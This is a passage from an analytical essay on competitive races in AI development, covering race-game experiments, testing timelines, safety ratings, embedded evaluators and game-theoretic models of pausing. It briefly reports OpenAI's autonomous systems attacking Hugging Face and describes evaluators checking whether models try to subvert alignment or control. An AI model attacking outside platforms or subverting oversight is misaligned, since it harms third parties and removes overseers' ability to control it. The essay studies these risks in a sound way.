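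For a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When both players are careful, either can take the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at little risk even if the maximum risk is 90%. In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always play Unsafe end up far worse off than two careful players. In the 10% group they end up slightly better off, so players there hardly faced a dilemma.

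Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. On average, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the others. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it didn't. They had also predicted that a player's taste for risk would matter, but Unsafe play wasn't predicted by which of six gambles a player picked, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

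Even the gap between the 10% group and the others is uncertain. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The gap is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for players' backgrounds.

In the main analysis, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. A second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller effect that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers hadn't planned to look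 for this effect, so confirming it would take a new experiment.

The evidence for the effect named in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the four versions of the main analysis that included position. In the two simplest versions, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to play Unsafe, perhaps because players who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead.

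Fernández Domingos and Han think players who were behind took more risks because they feared falling further behind. Another possible explanation is that, under the game's rules, a player who expects to lose has no setback to worry about and earns 1.4 units more per round from Unsafe play whatever the opponent does. An AI developer that is behind does have a setback to worry about, because its carelessness can also cause a disaster.

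Players in the experiment tended to copy each other, which suggests that carelessness spreads between competitors. Copying is the best response in the assurance game but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The results can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful, because every player had a rival.

### Language models in the same game

Language models would be a much cheaper way to study races if they behaved like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having seven models play the same game, each against itself, and comparing them with 340 people from the first experiment. Han and Fernández Domingos worked on this study too.

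Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%). People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Most of the seven models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and these figures don't show how safely any of them behaves outside the game.

People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns, though some moves fit none of them. People used all eleven, whereas Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. The best predictor of a player's next move also varied. It was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in the race for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the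 Gemini models.

A model can also make sensible-looking moves without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game then changed the model's choices only when P meant safe. The seven models might track the race better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

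In races with three to five players, describing the company's executive in the prompt could reverse the effect of falling behind. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Predictions of AI companies' behavior based on such models may therefore reflect how the prompt was written rather than how the companies would act.

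Simple theory doesn't predict people's behaviour well either. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model at its main setting, the share of Unsafe play is about 99% in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. People responded much less sharply to the risk.

### What the game leaves out

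The game resembles AI development in that speed brings immediate rewards, while the danger builds up and may cause harm later. But a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. That is closer to Tsoy's travel agencies, which pay for their own chatbots' mistakes, than to a catastrophe that harms everyone. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they bore all the harm from their own setbacks. Developers who would bear only part of the harm they risk causing would have even less reason to be careful.

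Other omissions have the opposite effect. The players couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, and had no customers, staff or regulators to punish them for carelessness. They also always knew their opponent's exact position, whereas AI companies hide their best models.

The finding most likely to carry over to companies is that people copy their opponent's last move. People often do this in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments too, and Google's and OpenAI's code reds were also quick responses to a competitor. But a code red redirects a company's effort without necessarily reducing its precautions.

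### Rushed proteins

Structural biology offers evidence about people whose careers depend on the race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores the quality of each one. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures to test whether competition lowers their quality.

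The study used three measures of quality. The first, resolution, is the finest detail the experiment could detect. The second, R-free, measures how badly the finished structure fits data the researchers set aside while building it. The third is the share of the protein's building blocks that the structure places at implausible angles. All three measure how well the researchers did the work, regardless of the protein's importance.

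Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. They based the predictions on what researchers could have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

The promising projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a visible race between teams. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner. The median project took about a year from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which would be about 0.35 ångström for resolution, compared with an average of 2.2.

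Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the poor quality of the structures of promising proteins, even if those proteins are harder to work on. Allowing for each protein's size made little difference to Hill and Stein's results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the American government pays to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers' structures. If difficulty were the cause, the link between promise and poor quality should have been just as strong for these groups, but it was weaker.

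Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences. The researchers they led to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This experiment and the comparison between groups are together better evidence that competition causes haste than anything in the AI companies' records.

The study also found that other researchers later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can also repair many faults later, but a catastrophe, unlike a poorly solved structure, can't be repaired. If AI otherwise follows the same pattern, developers will rush most on the capabilities they think most valuable, which may also be the most dangerous.

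### Testing times and late safety reports

The best-known evidence that an AI company cut its testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. The newspaper reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate the company's newest models, while one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

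Both explanations may be right, and a shorter test isn't always worse. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in relatively little time and with only simple set-ups. This suggests that automation hadn't made up for the lost time, at least for outside testers.

AI companies usually publish a safety report with an important model, but in 2025 several reports were late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. It had described the earlier version as experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and took about six weeks to publish a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model.

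These delays fit a market in which leads are short and a few weeks matter. But a report can be late even if the tests were on time, and companies under similar pressure behaved differently. xAI's delay may have more to do with its priorities than with its rivals, because a review of its practices in 2026 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model since January 2026, so a punctual report after that date may show only that the company obeyed the law.

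The time between finishing a model and releasing it also doesn't fully measure a company's caution. Outside testers often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. A company could therefore give testers six months before every release and still miss some of the dangers of using a model internally.

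### What the safety ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale from 0 to 4. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

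The grades are poor but don't show a collapse. In the previous edition, few companies got more than a C, and every company got a D or an F for its plans to keep highly advanced AI under control (Fortune, 2025). In the 2026 edition, the best grade for these plans was a C−, though most companies still got a D or worse. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its experts graded policies and disclosures as well as technical work, so a change in the grades doesn't necessarily mean a change in danger.

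The index contains one direct sign of a race to the bottom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses. They may have been following one another, but they were also seeking business from the same military customer.

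Governments probably did more than competition to bring about some of the improvements. Five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation.

The three companies with the best grades are also among the leaders in capability. This fits Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be more cautious than a follower. But leading companies also have more money for safety staff and public reports, and both raise a company's grade in the index. Position in the race doesn't obviously explain why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth or why xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

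### The case for a race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks recruits can counteract it by telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks people underestimate this influence because it comes from many separate decisions and is often unspoken.

The mechanism is plausible because the best AI researchers can choose between rich employers. But Amodei describes it only with a placeholder, "practice X", so outsiders can't check which company copied what, or when. The mechanism may weaken as AI does more of the research, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to please them.

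The safety index gives some support to the idea that companies compete over safety. OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment, thanks to a broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers, although it may have made these changes for other reasons.

A company can also compete on safety by holding a model back, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic gave up the additional customers that a general release would have brought. But the model was good at finding software flaws, which would have been a reason to restrict it even without rivals. Google and Anthropic had also held back their earlier chatbots, but they stopped doing so after ChatGPT came out.

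Holding a model back from customers doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the company can still use it to build the next one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes growing concern about how much AI is speeding up model development at Anthropic. A model kept inside a company may therefore do less harm through misuse but speed up the company's work as much as a released one would.

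### How embedded evaluators spread

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Their spread tests the race to the top better than Amodei's unnamed practice does, because most of the dates are public. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called on other companies to do the same. Altman promised almost immediately that OpenAI would follow.

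Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI.

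OpenAI's programme came about two months after Anthropic's pledge, but competition wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI. NPR notes that Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the AI field and the public. Both companies had also promised to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, but points out that OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention the promise.

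Altman replied so quickly that competition is the best explanation for OpenAI's promise. The programme itself looks more like an attempt to meet the Accord, the company's agreement with the government, which set a lower standard.

Anthropic also had an earlier trial to build on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. No company had to go first in that trial, and none could gain an advantage by refusing while the others took part. Part of the credit for the later programmes may therefore belong to METR, which had already persuaded four rivals to take part together.

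OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot is narrower than what Altman promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

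OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, especially as nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

This shows a weakness in the race to the top. A company can get much of the credit for a practice by adopting a weaker version under a similar name, because few recruits or customers will compare the details. The evaluators made that comparison easier by insisting on the right to describe their own limits. Without that right, critics would have found it much harder to tell how far OpenAI's programme fell short.

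### What competitors aren't allowed to learn

Competition also limits what embedded evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the gaps, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

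Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, but doing so may also have made the race less dangerous by keeping followers from catching up. Gan expects shared discoveries to lead to a slowdown, but this would require every developer to publish, so even a company that wanted more openness would have a reason to wait for the others.

METR was still able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic, which suggests that the company did not want evaluators only for show. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that its models had not reached a threshold meant to give early warning of the dangers of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

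### Who should set the terms

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks Anthropic shouldn't be the one to decide how the industry restrains itself. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his proposals, and Karpf argues that all of them would benefit the company. For example, requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

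Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that disobeys. He expects evaluators without such backing to become dependent on the companies they examine. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the same investors. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

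The companies have tried to address some of these objections. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they examine or depend on it financially. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts against the prediction that companies will capture their evaluators. But it came only weeks after the new arrangement began, and capture would probably take longer.

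None of this answers Gyges's point about authority. But Amodei doesn't want to leave everything to voluntary action. In November he proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would restrict the fastest company most, so it is harder to explain as a way of handicapping rivals. It could still help Anthropic, because a leading company may gain from a rule that makes overtaking harder.

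Karpf would rather have the government enforce the law and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would put AI companies in much the same position as Tsoy's travel agencies. Liability would work best for harms that a company can survive and pay for, and a catastrophe might not be one of them.

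## Can rivals slow down without a rule that binds them all?

The speed limit that Amodei proposed would require a law. Until there is one, a developer that slows down can only hope that its rivals will too. In several recent models, whether self-interested rivals slow down depends mostly on whether they can see each other doing so and respond in time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives the most hopeful answer. It studies two firms that care only about profit and have neither a regulator nor a contract. The firms can sometimes slow down, but they can often end up racing even when the profits and dangers are the same.

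### Two firms and a rising threshold

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and immediately sees what the other does. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the firms can't make it rise faster.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a shared risk of catastrophe, which may grow as the firm moves further above it. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

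As before, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β, so a firm that slows down earns less even if its rival slows down too.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. Under what they call the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on where the firms and the threshold stand:

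- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A leader may race to some distance above the threshold, whichever suits it best, and then pauses until the threshold or the follower reaches it. A leader that chooses to wait on the threshold itself moves along at speed g.
- Two level firms below the threshold race up to it, then move along it at speed g.
- Two level firms above the threshold pause if they are close to it and race if they are far above it.

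A follower can race even under a profile named after pacing, because in this model only the more capable firm's distance from the threshold creates danger. The follower can therefore catch up without making anyone less safe.

### Three levels of danger

A firm that switches from pacing to racing goes faster by 1 − g. If both firms switch, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm switches and the other's speed stays the same, the switching firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real hazard.

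| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

At low hazard, both firms are better off racing, so they would race even if they could sign a binding contract to slow down. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is low for them may be far too high for everyone else. At intermediate hazard, both would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about alone. At high hazard, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, because it avoids the danger until the rival catches up.

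In Fudenberg and Koh's main illustration, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, the discount rate r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so both profiles are equilibria. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the payoffs per unit of current profit are:

- Pacing forever: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- Racing forever: 1/(r + 0.9 − (α − β)) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

Both firms would therefore be 16% better off pacing. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, the leader's payoff is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have had from racing all along. Slowing down therefore risks only a small loss for this leader, and is worth trying if the rival has more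 than about a 17% chance of pacing too.

Pacing has to start near the threshold, though. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety only if they are less than 0.062 above the threshold, a distance they cover in 0.12 units of time at full speed. Beyond that point, the lost growth and continued danger of waiting outweigh the value they place on safety, so they race permanently. Nobody knows where the AI industry stands relative to such a threshold. If today's models are already well above it, this theory gives much less reason to expect voluntary restraint.

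A burst of speed doesn't prove that a firm has rejected pacing. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slightly above the threshold does best by racing a little further before waiting for the follower. An outsider would find it hard to tell this leader from one that never meant to stop.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

When safety advances faster, firms can grow quickly without danger and have less to gain from racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit numbers, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1. Racing and pacing are both equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and racing is no longer an equilibrium above 0.55.

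The result changes if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then makes racing less dangerous as well, because the racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. As g approaches 1, the extra growth from racing and the extra danger shrink together. If the hazard is κ times the distance, racing remains an equilibrium in the example however fast safety advances, as long as κ is below 4.

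Impatience also makes pacing harder when the hazard grows the further the race goes, because the worst danger comes late and an impatient firm gives it little weight. This matters for companies whose investors want quick returns.

### Hidden models

The hopeful part of this theory depends on each firm's ability to answer the other. Suppose instead that the two firms start level on the threshold and each picks a speed that it can never change. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm's payoffs are:

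| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Race | 0.417 | 0.345 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. When they can respond to each other immediately, a firm that speeds up gets 0.345 rather than 0.417, because its rival speeds up too.

AI companies fall in between, because they can see their rivals' products but not the models those rivals use internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out only after L, and the rival's own faster models take another L to reach the market. The cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L and keeps it permanently, because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

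With the numbers in the table, a cheating firm's payoff is 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L). This rises with the lag and equals the 0.400 payoff from pacing when L is about 0.61. During that lag, the cheating firm would earn about 84% more profit than it would by pacing. If the lag is longer, cheating is more profitable than pacing overall, and the firms can't sustain pacing. Secrecy makes no difference when the effective hazard is outside the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace even with a very short lag, and above the upper one, they can pace with any lag.

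Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. A rival needs to know only how fast a company is moving, not how, so evaluators could help without publishing trade secrets. METR's report on Anthropic came close to this by estimating the company's pace and leaving out most of the detail. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing by threatening to race if either one speeds up, so a report that one firm's pace had doubled would give the other a reason to race.

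### Doubts about the rival

Firms may also fear that a rival would never stop, whatever they did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simpler setting, where a firm that stops can't start again and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees the other perfectly and knows it to be rational, they coordinate easily. Beyond a certain level of danger, a firm would want to stop if its rival had. Either firm can therefore stop first at that level, knowing the other will follow.

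Now suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop, and news of a stop takes time to arrive. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. If news takes two units of time on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
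|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until there is a catastrophe |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Stopping together is an equilibrium, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

These percentages are low because catastrophe is almost certain in this race and stopping removes the danger completely. Firms that gained less from stopping together would need more trust.

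Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for both firms to stop. If two firms agree to stop on the same day, either could keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. This is dangerous when news is slow, because the firm may race on alone for a long time after the other has stopped. Fast news makes it less dangerous, so the firm has more reason to wait. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%, they can still agree to stop together when the average delay in news is longer than 2.3 units of time. With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3, that agreement fails and every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Below 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first and let the other follow.

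In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never hurts. There each firm knows the other is rational, and a firm that paused by mistake can start again. Embedded evaluators would therefore help most where companies already have some confidence in each other, or where the evaluators report very quickly.

### One developer acting alone

The outlook is gloomier in Gan's model of three developers, where each developer's research share stays fixed for the whole race. If one developer commits to a low share, its rivals can adjust their own shares in response, but no developer can promise to slow down only as long as the others do.

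Suppose one of three developers cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the share that would be best for all three under a common rule. Its two rivals then cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would bring. Most of it comes from the first developer's own systems, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had stayed at 50%.

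The restrained developer pays heavily for this. It finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops from one in three to just over 1%. Gan sets the prize at three times each developer's stake, which is what it has to lose in a catastrophe apart from the prize. If the stake is worth 1, his formulas give these average payoffs:

| | Restrained developer | Each rival | Risk of catastrophe |
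|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% |
| One cuts research to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.0 | 57% |
| Common rule at 0.06% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 6% |

The developer that slows down ends up about a fifth worse off, even counting its better chance of survival, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. A company in this position could sincerely believe the race was very dangerous and still decide not to slow down alone. All three would be far better off under the common rule, but each would gain by breaking it if the others followed it, so a promise alone wouldn't keep them to it.

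A developer that restrains itself more mildly gives up less, but it also reduces the risk less. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs only to 46%, and the risk falls to 68%. A rule holding every developer to 10% would lower the risk to 52%.

### When a little restraint makes rivals faster

In Gan's model, developers respond to a rival's restraint because it improves their own chances of winning. A better chance gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a small change in speed matters most to a developer whose chance of winning is close to one half. In a field of three or more equal developers, each starts below one half, so one developer's restraint brings the others closer to it and gives them a reason to speed up.

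Suppose the developers start level, all of them could still go faster, and one slows down slightly. The others slow down too if the ratio of the prize to the stake is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is below. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. With two developers, therefore, the other always slows down too.

Gan's main example has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. A large slowdown does affect them, because it leaves the two rivals with nearly even chances, and they then have little to gain from improving their odds further and a good deal to lose. If the ratio were 2, a slight slowdown by one would make the other two slightly faster. With four or five developers and a ratio of 3, all of them would already be at their research limit, so a slight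 slowdown by one would not change the others' speed.

This result counts against the hope that a modest pause by one company will start a general slowdown. The effect is small, and it depends on a formula for winning that Gan chose for convenience. The analysis also leaves out what rivals might infer from a pause about a company's intentions. But it shows that rivals who fully understand the danger may still respond to restraint by speeding up.

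### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is more pessimistic still. Two states each decide when to deploy AGI, and whichever does so first pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Coming second: SpV − (1 − p)D

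A catastrophe would harm a state equally whether it deployed first or came second, so the size of that harm doesn't affect which is better. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)p). But deploying brings a positive return on average only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). When V is between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

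Suppose that I is 10, D is 200, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything. The suicide region then covers values of V from 12.5 to 62.5. If V is 40, deploying first yields −18 and coming second yields −40. Doubling D, the loss from a catastrophe, raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't stop the race in Tan's model, whereas a greater hazard favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's.

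A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −60 to it. Deploying first would be worth −50 even if AGI were worth nothing to it, so it would still rather deploy first. This is the purely moral case for racing, and both states can believe it about each other.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that when a state waits, its rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same risk. But if neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −18. So a state that was sure its rival would wait should wait too, as in the assurance game. With the numbers above, waiting is better if the rival is more than 55% likely to wait. Delay would also leave more time for safety research, which improves p in Tan's formula.

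Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This seems too strong for the suicide region, where the states need only enough confidence in each other to pause. The argument is better when V is above the upper limit, because a state would then want to deploy even if its rival were certain to wait. An agreement would have to change what the states stand to gain. Tan suggests sharing the prize. If each side got half, neither would gain by being first.

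Tan thinks verification would help early on, because a state that knows its rival is years from deployment can wait. Near the end of the race, it could have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

### Why the models disagree

The biggest difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can each slow down on condition that the other does too, and speed up again if it doesn't. Gan's developers could have a strong reason to stay slow if cheating led back to racing, because each would then get a payoff of 0.48 instead of 1.58. But they choose only once, so they can't threaten to resume racing. Tan's states can't either, because deployment ends the game.

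A threat to race later also works only if the competition continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms go on earning profits indefinitely, so they always have something to lose from a renewed race. In Gan's model, the race ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and in Tan's it ends with the first deployment of AGI. The dispute over whether AI has a finish line therefore also matters for cooperation, because developers who expect one decisive moment have less reason to trust each other as it approaches.

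The models also differ on how much danger a developer can remove by holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, all the danger comes from the leader, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. In Gan's model, each of three developers causes a third of the danger when they all go at the same speed. In Tan's model, a state that waits removes no danger, because its rival deploys in its place.

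The AI industry has features of each. Companies revise their plans often and overtake one another, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better than the assumption that each chooses its speed once. But there are more than two companies, and much of their work is secret. The argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms only if they all see each stop immediately. The code reds at Google and OpenAI show that companies can respond to a rival's advance within weeks. A rival's slowdown is harder to see than a product launch, and there is much less evidence of how companies would respond to it.

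### How long rivals have to respond

Two countries that agree to pause face the same problem of hidden progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such an agreement could last without outside enforcement. In this calculation, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

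During a pause, either country could secretly resume development. The other is safe as long as it can discover this and respond before the advance becomes decisive. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, and so does the speed of any secret programme. After a 24-month pause, the country that is behind could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

The less time countries have to respond to cheating, the more monitoring they need to deter it. Eventually monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months. Racing is an equilibrium even before then, so cooperation could last up to 18.9 months but might end sooner.

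| Terms of the pause | Month until which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible from the start |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. Gan assumed the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the exact months mean little. The general point that a pause gets harder to police if data centres keep growing is more convincing. An agreement that also limited their growth should last longer.

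A mutual pause is also harder to police when the follower has more computing power. If the follower had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip controls could therefore make a pause easier to police by limiting China's computing power, but only if they didn't also convince China that the United States didn't intend to pause.

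## If rivals drop out, does the reason to race go with them?

The racing rationale starts from the premise that a rival will build advanced AI if we do not. The premise becomes false if the rival drops out, whether by choice, through bankruptcy or because a government has cut off its chips. Anyone who was racing only because of that rival should then slow down. For the whole rationale to lapse, though, five things have to be true:

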